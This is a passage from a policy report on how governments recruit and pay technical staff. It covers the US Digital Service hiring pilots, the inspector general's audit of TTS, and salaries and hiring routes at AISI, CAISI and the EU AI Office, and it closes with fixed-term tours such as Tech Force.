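These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. Interior's baseline is a single round, and the pilot team had looked for agencies with recent failures, whose next attempt might have gone better anyway. The US Digital Service both managed the pilots and assessed the results. Its administrator advertised the jobs to about 500,000 Twitter followers, which an ordinary agency could not do. The team's main measure was how many people managers selected, which does not show how well those people did their jobs.

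Another test by the pilot team gives better evidence for using specialists. Two human-resources reviewers assessed all 388 résumés against the criteria the specialists had written. Their decisions differed from the specialists' and varied widely from each other, so giving reviewers better criteria was not enough. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, and a third specialist had to settle 27% of the résumés at Health and Human Services and 20% at Interior. Interviews then eliminated about two-thirds of the people who had passed the résumé review.

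The method took a lot of staff time. On average each specialist spent 57.5 hours on a round, and each of two human-resources employees spent 115. The U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots* puts the cost at $3,346 a hire if a round fills ten jobs, compared with a federal benchmark of $10,561. If the round filled only one job, that hire would cost more than $33,000, so the pilot team required at least five vacancies for the same role.

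The first pilots weren't especially fast at producing a certificate, the list of eligible candidates. Health and Human Services took three and a half months to go from announcement to certificate, and Interior took two and a half. Once managers had the list, they made their first selections in 11 to 16 days, compared with a government average of 37, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019). Software for reviewing résumés and scheduling interviews later helped other agencies reach the certificate in about five and a half weeks.

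To protect the specialists' time, both agencies stopped accepting applications at midnight on the day the hundredth arrived. Each announcement closed within two days. The US Digital Service conceded that this favoured the fastest applicants and people who knew about the job in advance. A larger limit did not solve the problem. FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies closed* reported that ten agencies advertising jointly for data scientists reached their limit of 500 applicants in under 48 hours.

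The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* lists 17 completed hiring rounds, including the first two. They attracted 6,450 applicants, of whom specialists found 933 qualified. Managers made 406 selections, and 274 people accepted. Hiring varied greatly between rounds. The State Department hired 73 foreign affairs officers from one announcement, while the Environmental Protection Agency hired one information-technology specialist from 102 applicants. In the joint data-science round, managers made 105 selections but only 50 people accepted. Several agencies may have selected the same people, and some candidates probably turned the job down over pay or found work elsewhere.

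### A rule for every agency

Congress adopted part of the idea in the Chance to Compete Act, which became law in December 2024. The act requires OPM to move competitive hiring from self-assessment to technical assessments, defined as job-specific tests that let applicants demonstrate relevant skills and do not rely mainly on applicants' ratings of themselves. It also authorises "talent teams" in OPM and the agencies to support hiring.

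In the *Merit Hiring Plan* of May 2025, OPM and the White House told agencies to immediately stop using self-ratings to rank applicants, and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. Agencies can still use self-ratings to check minimum qualifications. The plan also encourages agencies to share certificates, so an engineer who narrowly misses one job can get an offer for another without applying again.

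An agency can meet these rules without copying the 2019 pilots. It can use a standard government test or a private contractor's assessment, without having its own engineers interview anyone. Such tests take less time than two rounds of interviews and may suit common jobs well, but they are less likely to suit an unusual research post that has no established test.

The ranking system also changed. Under the "rule of many", which OPM finalized in a September 2025 regulation, an agency can set a passing score or send the manager a fixed number or percentage of eligible applicants.

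Other parts of the 2025 policy made hiring harder. President Trump froze most civilian hiring on 20 January, with exceptions for national security and some other work, and FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Freeze Extended; OPM Deemphasizes Essay Importance in Hiring* (2025) reports that the freeze was extended to 15 October. An order in October required each agency to set up a committee to approve every vacancy it wanted to fill. The *Merit Hiring Plan* also added four essay questions for most jobs, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders. An engineer might reasonably see that question as a test of political loyalty, which the 1883 reforms were meant to remove from hiring.

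By 2026 OPM was again urging agencies to recruit technologists. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early in their careers. Starr wants agencies to use AI in hiring, for example to highlight the relevant lines of a résumé for a human reviewer. The 2019 pilot team advised against automated résumé screening after Amazon and Google said they had abandoned their own attempts, partly because the algorithms reinforced existing bias. AI systems have improved greatly since then, but an agency would still have to check them for that bias.

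### What the inspector general found at TTS

The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA's Technology Transformation Services Violated Hiring Rules and Overpaid Incentives* (2025) examines how 18F's parent office, TTS, used its freedom to hire. It covers 32 hiring rounds that brought in 161 people between April 2021 and March 2024. The findings are about TTS as a whole and are not specific to 18F, which the administration had closed by the time the report came out.

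The auditors' main complaint was about direct hire, which TTS used in 21 of the 32 hiring rounds. Under OPM's rules, an agency using this authority must consider applicants in the order they apply and take those who are qualified. TTS instead compared applicants to find the best, without applying the veterans' preference that would normally apply in a competition. OPM had criticized this practice in October 2023, and the auditors found that TTS continued it.

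TTS also had trouble showing that it needed direct-hire authority. It said candidates were scarce, yet it routinely received hundreds of applications. OPM had rejected GSA's request for the authority in 2021 because GSA had not supported its case. When GSA asked again in 2023, it could not show that other methods had failed, because it had already been using direct hire improperly. Good engineers may still have been scarce, since specialists in the 2019 pilots rejected more than four-fifths of the applicants.

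Veterans made up 9% of TTS's staff in 2024, compared with 26% across GSA in 2023. The acting director told the auditors that veterans "may not have the experience needed to perform the job". Some of the gap may reflect the kind of work TTS did, but the remark made it harder to argue that the office had treated veterans fairly.

The auditors also found signs of favouritism. Some announcements closed after one day because TTS had capped applications at as few as 100. In September 2024 an employee wrote a detailed plan for the upcoming hiring actions of five TTS staff, including the announcement for her own promotion. The 2019 pilots had used equally low caps, but a cap is more worrying when managers already know whom they want to hire.

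The findings on pay are less clear. TTS gave all 82 fellows it hired in 2022 and 2023 for the US Digital Corps, an early-career programme, a recruitment incentive of 25% of salary for each of two years. In one example in the audit, a fellow's incentive comes to about $31,000 over the two years. GSA recommended no more than 10% for such jobs, and the programme had attracted thousands of applicants. TTS paid the 2023 group more than $1 million without doing the required annual review of whether the incentive was still necessary.

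It also awarded more than $1.5 million in higher starting salaries to people with supposedly superior qualifications, often relying on outdated evidence of their earlier pay. More than 70% of the 64 awards that the auditors reviewed left the new employee earning more than before. In one of the auditors' six examples, a person's pay rose from $100,000 to $157,428. But two of the six examples involved unemployed people, and the auditors counted their entire new salaries as increases. The inspector general also compared TTS's pay with the median for all computer occupations, which include support technicians as well as senior engineers.

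The head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which includes TTS, disagreed with the audit's methods. He said that the agency was committed to hiring the most qualified technologists, that limits on applications were common across government, and that GSA's human resources office was responsible for many of the decisions. He also argued that new procedures had made several recommendations unnecessary and that the auditors had compared TTS's pay grades with those of an office doing different work. The inspector general rejected these arguments and kept all the recommendations.

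The auditors deliberately looked for hiring rounds with odd features, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common the abuses were. But they were right about the central legal point. An agency that wants to rank engineers can use an authority that permits ranking. Under direct hire, specialists can still set a demanding pass mark and interview applicants, as the US Digital Service explained in 2019, but the agency must then treat everyone who passes as qualified and may not pick favourites. GSA still uses direct hire, according to a 2026 announcement quoted by FedScoop.

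### What made hiring faster

The US Digital Service reduced the average time from application to offer from 150 business days (about seven months) in 2014 to 34 (about seven weeks) by September 2016. Peña and Stokes also give a starting figure of 180 business days, measured from first contact. The unit also shortened its personnel security process from 67 days to 20.

Jennifer Anastasoff, a founding member who worked on hiring, credited a large investment in staff for the speed. Six people reviewed and processed applications, and someone updated every candidate at least once a week. Engineers and designers assessed applicants at each stage. The team tracked where applications got stuck and sent candidates all the security forms at once. Recruiters also approached people who were not looking for a government job. Anastasoff said that other agencies had the same legal powers.

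She had an interest in crediting her own team. OPM had also introduced the special authority for digital teams in the middle of that period, so new legal powers may explain part of the improvement. 18F reported cutting its hiring time by 70%, but it used both Schedule A and dedicated recruiters, so the effect of each is unclear there too. Even then, 18F's former director of talent said a quick hire often took three to four months from finding a candidate to the first day of work.

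The Internal Revenue Service had direct-hire authority but not enough capacity to process applications. It used the authority to help hire 31,000 people in fiscal 2023, but more than a third of the hires missed the 80-day target. FEDweek's *'Aging Systems,' Other Problems Hampering IRS Hiring Surge, Audit Says* attributes the delays to old computer systems, poor communication and too many applicants. The agency was hiring on a far larger scale than any digital-service unit, so some of its problems were specific to it. The 2019 pilots instead tested better assessment under the ordinary rules, and they produced more hires from shorter lists.

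The Schedule A hiring authority let the units recruit from a narrow field, set their own standards and offer fixed terms without a USAJOBS competition, and direct-hire authority let them skip ranking candidates. Neither authority helped them find good engineers, tell them apart from convincing but unqualified applicants, or speed up background checks. Specialist assessors improved the choice of candidates. Dedicated recruiters probably account for most of the time saved, since much of the delay came from applications waiting for someone to act on them.

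A testing body as small as CAISI will rarely have five identical vacancies or eight specialists to spare for a full assessment round. It could share a round with other agencies that need similar skills. For a single unusual post, it could make an excepted appointment after two of its own researchers interview the candidates. This would take much less time, but the body would need to record why it chose one candidate over the others.

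## How do AI oversight bodies recruit, and what do they pay?

Since 2024 AISI has appointed technical specialists without full open competitions, under conditions it agreed in advance with the regulator of civil service hiring. It also pays them far more than the base salaries for their grades. The other two main AI oversight bodies face tighter limits. CAISI can hire quickly and offers salaries close to AISI's upper levels, but none of its teams was hiring in September 2026. The EU AI Office expects to fill about 40 posts in 2027, but it must use a fixed pay scale and can recruit only EU citizens.

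### How AISI got permission to skip open competition

British civil service jobs normally go to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule. Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, it can allow exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, or for a government employment initiative, such as a scheme that helps former prisoners into work.

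The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI came to use this power. In 2024 the institute explained that the people it wanted were used to starting a new job about a week after applying. Its parent department, DSIT, then made a business case based on the needs of the civil service, arguing that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal and needed AI skills that DSIT could not find elsewhere in government.

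At senior levels, a department normally has to ask the regulator about each exception. AISI and the regulator instead piloted "class approvals", which give a department permission to fill a type of role by exception, within set limits, before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI's limits covered the kinds of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. Behavioural interviews explore how candidates work with others and have handled difficult situations.

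The first approvals covered a few people. AISI had to report on its appointments, and the regulator checked that it met the conditions. Once AISI strengthened its processes and reporting, the regulator raised DSIT's "exception allowance", the number of such appointments the department could make. The regulator has since extended class approvals to other organisations.

It has not given a total for AISI, but it publishes the names of most people appointed at or above Pay Band 2, normally a director's grade. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 AISI appointees in one six-month reporting period, all on 24-month appointments. The list includes people by salary as well as by grade, so software and research engineers appear alongside the heads of testing and alignment. Fifteen is a minimum for that period, since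 the list leaves out lower-paid staff, but it is still a large number for an institute with little more than 100 technical staff.

Exceptions are fairly common. The regulator considered 442 across the civil service between January and November 2025, including 176 at Pay Band 2 or above, according to *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* by its chief executive (Owen, 2025). Class approvals are much rarer, and the regulator grants them only for what it considers a compelling need.

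The regulator's account of the pilot is favourable, as expected from an organisation describing its own work. It includes no figures for how long AISI takes to hire someone or how well the recruits perform. A one-week process seems unlikely, because AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, then puts them through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The main benefit may be that AISI can design these assessments itself and make an offer as soon as it finds someone good enough.

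AISI also avoided the mistake of 18F's parent office, TTS, which ranked applicants under an authority that did not allow it. AISI asked its regulator first and accepted limits and reporting requirements in return for more freedom. The names of most of its senior appointees are public, so anyone who suspects favouritism can look them up.

Another advantage is that AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting limits this freedom, because the two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. Some AISI jobs need no clearance, but a researcher who moves to London for a 24-month appointment could spend all of it waiting to qualify for classified work.

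### AISI's salaries

AISI's *Expression of Interest- Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team*, an advertisement from mid-2026, lists most of the institute's technical salary offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, including a base salary and a technical talent allowance. Staff receive the allowance with the rest of their pay and can spend it as they like. AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, to their pension.

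| Level | Base salary | Technical talent allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

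Suppose AISI offers a research engineer £110,000 at Level 5. The base salary is £61,620 and the allowance is £48,380, or 44% of the total. AISI also contributes £17,851 to the engineer's pension, which brings the package to about £128,000. That contribution is a percentage of the base salary only. The same percentage of the full £110,000 would be £31,867, about £14,000 more. The allowance therefore costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary, and the engineer builds up a smaller pension.

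Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the difference in pay between them comes entirely from the allowance. DSIT can use the allowance to raise pay for scarce specialists without changing the salaries of others in the same grades.

AISI advertised a non-technical job, pay and reward lead, at £44,620 with no allowance, which gives an idea of ordinary civil service pay. That is close to the Level 4 base salary of £47,355, but a technical colleague at Level 4 earns about twice as much once the allowance is included. The gap between AISI and government digital teams is probably smaller, because other departments can also pay allowances to digital specialists under a common pay framework. AISI places its technical jobs outside that framework because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

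AI companies pay far more than oversight bodies. Technical workers at the top companies can easily earn packages worth more than $1 million, and a few have received hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025. Much of this pay is usually in company shares, which can rise or fall in value before employees can sell them.

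A $1 million package is worth about £750,000. The Level 5 engineer's salary and pension contribution come to roughly a sixth of that, and AISI's top offer to less than a quarter. Those ratios apply to experienced people whom the leading companies want. An engineer early in their career, or one whose alternative is a university or an ordinary London software company, would give up much less by joining AISI.

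AISI's managers still consider pay an unsolved problem. They list pay, reward and retention among the top priorities of the director and chief technical officer. The pay and reward lead's tasks include the technical allowance and "non-standard reward approaches".

### CAISI has fast hiring rules but no open jobs

In February 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent, advertised under direct-hire authority for someone to evaluate American and foreign AI systems (*Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, 2026). The salary was $121,785 to $197,200 (about £92,000 to £148,000), close to AISI's pay from Level 4 upwards.

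NIST has its own pay-for-performance system, with a few broad bands in place of the 15 grades that cover most federal office workers. The job was open at band IV, which required a year of specialised experience equivalent to grade 12 on the ordinary scale, and at band V, which required a year equivalent to grade 14. Broad bands let managers offer a good candidate more without a promotion, but pay is still capped. NIST (2025) advertised a similar CAISI job in December 2025 that paid up to $195,200. Each job's maximum matches that year's cap on most federal salaries.

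The application was fairly simple. NIST asked for a résumé of no more than two pages and made the four essay questions optional and unscored. Everyone who met the minimum qualifications would go forward to the hiring manager. But besides experience in machine learning or software engineering, those qualifications included "customer service", one of four general skills that the government expects of all its information-technology specialists.

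The conditions of employment were less attractive. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years, but it could also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job would end automatically unless the agency certified in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". A researcher with a secure job elsewhere might worry more about the trial period than about the salary. The successful applicant would also have to pass a drug test and file a financial disclosure every year.

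NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, but by the end of September 2026 none of them was hiring. NIST gives no reason, but a lack of money is a likely one. At the maximum salary, CAISI's $11.0 million budget would pay for only 55 people, even if CAISI spent nothing on benefits, travel or computing. If money is the reason, direct-hire authority would not help CAISI add staff.

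CAISI's employees must also be US citizens, which rules out many of the foreign researchers who work at American universities and AI companies. They must work in person in Washington or in San Francisco, close to several of the companies that might hire them away.

NIST has other ways to bring people in. Its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. CAISI's applied systems team also takes research associates through the National Academies, which accept applications twice a year. Under another programme, universities employ associates to work on NIST projects, but these associates do not necessarily have the skills CAISI lacks. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised a job supporting NIST's AI programmes and asked for a bachelor's degree in social science or a related field. The associate would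 help finish publications, sort public comments and follow legislation. This could free specialists' time, but it would not give CAISI another person who can test a model.

### The EU AI Office pays by experience

The EU AI Office had the power to fine companies from August 2026, but it was still recruiting the staff to use it. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), published that July, invited interest in about 40 enforcement jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission expected to fill them during 2027, but they depend on that year's budget and on the EU's next long-term budget, and it reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

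The successful applicants will be contract agents, non-permanent staff the European Commission uses when it has too few officials in a specialised field. Their first contract lasts one year, and managers can extend it to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test set by the EU's personnel selection office.

Applicants have to register in the selection office's general database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a job opens, officials search the forms for good matches and may invite those people to take the test or attend an interview. A strong candidate could therefore apply by the September 2026 deadline and hear nothing for months. Even candidates who pass the test are not guaranteed an offer.

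EU pay depends on a person's function group and grade. University-level specialists belong to function group IV. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) shows how contract agents' experience sets their starting grade, and Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists the monthly salary for each grade from July 2025.

| Experience | Starting grade | Basic monthly salary | Basic annual salary |
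|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,392 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,410 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,335 |

Allowances add a good deal to this. A machine-learning specialist with ten years' experience, a spouse and one child would start on €60,410 and could get about €10,400 a year in household and child allowances. People who move from another country usually receive a further 16%, which would bring the total to about €82,000 (a little over £70,000). EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and it is often lower. Even so, the specialist's salary would be much lower than that of a Level 5 engineer at AISI.

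The scale also doesn't adjust pay for scarce skills. The AI Office's technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists all belong to function group IV, so a machine-learning expert and a project coordinator with the same experience start on the same basic salary. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI experts.

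The European Commission's AI Office has recruited more slowly than planned. When it launched in 2024, officials planned for more than 140 staff, according to BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of at least 160. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Parliament that it had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

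About half of them work in the two units that handle AI safety and enforcement, the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Virkkunen's reply counted more than 40 people in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure in late July. The two units together had 71 staff when the enforcement powers began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Adding all 40 new posts would bring them to 111. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units needed at least 200.

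Senior posts were hard to fill too. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that job and the head of the safety unit's were both still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office part-time, but they cannot replace investigators who follow a company every day.

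Low pay is only part of the explanation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, said that some candidates took other jobs while the AI Office was processing their applications. (Transformer disclosed that the institute helps to fund its publisher.) Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed to the small number of AI experts with EU citizenship, many of whom prefer the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

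There is also informal pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advertisement for an administrative assistant at the AI Office, encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, but it reserves no posts by nationality and says selection will be on merit. The citizenship rule, by contrast, excludes people, including British and American researchers who already live in Brussels.

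The assistant's duties may include organising recruitment for the enforcement teams. The US Digital Service's experience suggests that such help can save a lot of time, but the AI Office sought it late. Applications for the job closed on 17 August 2026, two weeks after the Office's enforcement powers began.

### A regulator that borrows lawyers

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers and anti-competitive conduct, has had its own data and technology unit since 2018. The unit's data scientists and engineers work on cases with lawyers and economists. A permanent team suits a regulator with a steady flow of investigations, because its specialists learn what evidence a case needs and can apply that knowledge to the next one.

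The CMA also uses outsiders, but mostly for legal work. The Civil Service Commission lists 12 CMA appointees alongside AISI's 15. All 12 CMA appointees are lawyers on loan from private firms for five to eight months. None of the CMA's technologists is on the list, possibly because it hired them through ordinary competitions or on lower salaries.

Britain has many law firms, which can spare staff for a few months and gain from the experience. An AI regulator could borrow lawyers in the same way, which would help a body like the EU AI Office with large cases. Borrowing engineers is harder because few companies build frontier models, and those are the companies under investigation.

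### The American AI talent surge

The US government tried to recruit AI specialists on a much larger scale before most of these bodies had established themselves. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge" across federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management authorised agencies to use direct hire for AI jobs and to make temporary excepted appointments of up to four years. The White House set up a single website for applicants, and agencies held joint recruitment events.

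Two fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI and related jobs in the two weeks after the order, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). Agencies and special programmes had hired more than 172 people by the end of March 2024. Agencies recruited at least 150 directly, the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme brought in 21, and the US Digital Service one. About 30% of the job announcements used direct-hire authority.

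The task force's count included "AI-enabling" staff, such as product managers, lawyers and technical recruiters, as well as AI experts, and it relied on numbers the agencies reported themselves. Most of the jobs involved using AI in public services or writing policy about it. The surge therefore shows that an appeal to public service can attract many applicants, but it is much weaker evidence that such an appeal can attract people who can test frontier models.

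OPM (2024) reported more than 250 "AI practitioners" hired in the first year. Civilian agencies planned to hire at least 500 more by September 2025, and said they currently needed over 350 beyond that. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* gives the overall projection as 750 new hires by that month.

Lawfare described the surge as in jeopardy in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. By late April, most of the more than 200 experts recruited under Biden had gone, according to former officials who spoke to Bennett (2025) for *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*. Some had been using AI to shorten Social Security waiting times or simplify tax filing. Yet in early April the new administration had told every agency to recruit more people with AI experience, as Bennett notes in TIME.

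Many of the recruits would still have been in their trial periods, when agencies can dismiss people easily. The quick appointments used to hire them also gave them little protection. In 2024 Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, warned that the surge might become a "talent blip" (Stanford Law School). He worried that the government had no forecast of how many AI staff it needed and no separate job classification for them. A change of president ended the surge before those weaknesses could.

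### Do mission and access make up for lower pay?

The task force conceded that government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical jobs. AI oversight bodies therefore advertise other benefits, mainly important work, access to unreleased models and plenty of computing power.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring route for specialists | Appointment by exception, with class approvals | Direct hire | Contract agent, chosen from a database |
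| Length of appointment | 24 months for the senior staff named in 2025 | Extendable up to four years | One year, renewable up to six |
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost any nationality | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Salary in pounds | £65,000–£145,000 | About £92,000–£148,000 | About £46,000–£67,000, plus allowances |
| Recruitment in autumn 2026 | Eight listings in October | No teams hiring in September | About 40 posts expected in 2027 |

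The best-known case for working at AISI is *Why I joined AISI* by its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving writes that he expected to have much more influence there than on a company's safety team, because so few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed that AISI was the better choice. He had also felt uneasy at companies because his safety research might speed up AI development as a whole, but he was confident that his work at AISI was doing good.

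Irving's essay shows that this argument can persuade someone with excellent other options. But he wrote it to encourage others to apply, and people who turned AISI down have no reason to publish essays on its website. His case is also better evidence that a mission can attract a senior researcher than that it can keep one, because he has since left.

Access to models is a benefit of working at AISI. For example, its cyber team tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release. Engineers at Anthropic can also work with that company's unreleased models, usually earlier and with more computing power, but AISI can offer the chance to compare models from several companies. Its access and computing are therefore likely to appeal most to university researchers, who often have neither. To recruit from AI companies, it has to rely more on its mission and its influence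 on government.

AISI's offer seems to be good enough for a fair number of people. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, of whom about 90 were technical. By June 2026 it reported about 200, with more than 100 in technical roles. The two counts may use different definitions, but AISI seems at least to have maintained the size of its technical staff while paying much less than the companies.

AISI's vacancies suggest that it has more difficulty filling senior roles. *Current openings at AI Security Institute* had eight listings in October 2026, including ones for an engineering lead and the leader of a research programme on AI agents, and a call for people interested in becoming research director. Half of the eight were general expressions of interest that AISI may keep open permanently, and any organisation of 200 people has some vacancies. But companies can offer the most to experienced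 research leaders, so a shortage would probably appear among them first.

The EU AI Office is a harder test of the idea that mission can replace pay. It can demand access to models, which AISI cannot, and it has attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting from September that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the safety unit still had only about 40 people. At least two of the Office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. Their reasons are not public, but AISI has a higher pay scale, and they could move there and still work on AI safety.

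A sense of mission can therefore persuade some specialists to accept a fraction of a company's salary, but it gives a government little advantage over another public body that has the same mission, pays better and hires faster. Nor does it help when nationality rules exclude a candidate or an institute has no money for new jobs. AISI could show how well its offer works by publishing how many technical candidates decline it at each level, and whether they cite pay, the length of the appointment or the wait for security clearance.

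## Do fixed-term tours work, and what happens when people leave?

A tour of duty is a fixed period of government service, usually one to four years, after which the employer expects the person to leave. Digital-service units used tours to hire people who did not want a civil service career, and AISI and CAISI now hire specialists on similar terms. Tours do bring people in, but how much work the unit gets done depends on how soon it replaces each person who leaves and whether the replacement can continue the work.

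### Five American programmes

The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme began in 2012 and places experienced outsiders in federal agencies, originally for a year. According to The Hill's *GOP leader pushes to preserve Obama’s tech fellow program*, it had recruited about 100 fellows by 2016 from employers such as Google and the New York Times. Some fellows became chief technology officers of agencies, and one group founded 18F. The programme rested on an executive order that a later president could cancel, so members of both parties proposed putting it into law. Congress did so in January 2017.

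18F and the US Digital Service offered longer stays. 18F hired most of its staff for two-year terms, which it could renew once. After the US Digital Service became the US DOGE Service, its permanent team kept about 70 people and continued recruiting for two-year terms, according to Nextgov's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government*.

The US Digital Corps recruits people at the start of their careers. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) had proposed a two-year fellowship in which young technologists would rotate between agencies and then compete for faster entry to the civil service. GSA launched the corps in August 2021, and the first 40 fellows started in June 2022. GSA reported that this was the first federal job for 83% of them. GSA employs the fellows and lends them to other agencies. Those who finish successfully can move into permanent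 posts, so the corps is as much a way into the civil service as a fixed-term tour.

Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the largest of the five. OPM screens the applicants, but each agency employs and pays its own fellows. In Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025), OPM director Scott Kupor contrasted this arrangement with the US Digital Service, which helped agencies project by project.

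The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, sets out its fellowship rules in *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). The fellowship is designed for people to leave. Fellows serve two years, which the department can extend to four if a programme still needs them, and they have no right to another federal job afterwards. Technology companies can nominate their own employees, and OPM expects those companies to help former fellows find private jobs.

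### Tech Force's slow start

Mahmood notes that more than 35,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in its first month. OPM wanted a first cohort of 1,000 by September 2026, but only about 500 engineers had started work by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

Much of the delay came after people were selected. In May the programme had hired roughly 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. By June about 60 had started, and the number at work then grew by roughly 90 a month until November. At that pace, the programme would have 1,000 people at work in spring 2027, when the earliest fellows would be about halfway through their terms.

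Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed the time it takes to bring on a new employee. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services as secure. He wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and was briefly on administrative leave because of it. OPM insists that it will reach its goal.

Money is another obstacle, because agencies have to pay the salaries from their existing budgets. *US Tech Force*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the programme with the Presidential Management Fellows, in which OPM also chose candidates and left agencies to hire them. Over the ten years before that scheme ended in 2025, on average half the finalists never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably deterred some agencies.

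Even a full Tech Force would be small compared with the government's recent loss of technology staff. Nearly 20,000 technology employees left their federal jobs in 2025, according to OPM data in Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). If OPM recruited 1,000 fellows every year and all of them served two years, the government would have 2,000 at a time, about a tenth of the number who left that year.

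### Why hire someone who will leave?

The main argument for tours is that an engineer who would never accept a civil service career may still take two years away from industry. The Augusta Free Press reported that Senator Mark Warner, a sponsor of the 2016 bill on the innovation fellows, wanted "an injection of private sector expertise without creating bureaucratic bloat". It is hard to say how many recruits would have refused a permanent job, since most tour programmes never offered one.

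Tours also bring in fresh skills, which matters more in AI than it did in web design. A researcher who left a frontier company in 2024 has not used the training methods and internal tools of 2026, so a steady flow of newcomers helps an institute keep up. This benefit is limited, though, because AISI's existing staff regularly test new models, which keeps them more up to date than most people outside industry.

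People on tours may also be franker, because someone who does not need a promotion can tell a senior official that a project is failing. But they will soon need another job, and an AI evaluator's most likely employers include the companies whose models they have been testing. Digital-service engineers who worked on systems such as visa databases seldom had this conflict of interest.

Former staff can also describe in public what went wrong. That may become harder if OPM carries out its plan to make all federal employees sign nondisclosure agreements. In November 2026, two House members introduced a bill to block the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

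The most familiar objection to fixed-term tours is that knowledge leaves with the person. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, praises a fellow who was the only front-end engineer on the modernisation of PubMed Central, the National Institutes of Health's library of medical papers. The fellow delivered the project early and under budget. But when the only engineer on part of a system leaves, the next one has to work out the reasons for each decision from the code and whatever notes exist.

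Short stays can also distort which projects people choose. Someone with 18 months left has good reason to build something new that they can finish in time, and little reason to start a five-year replacement of an old system.

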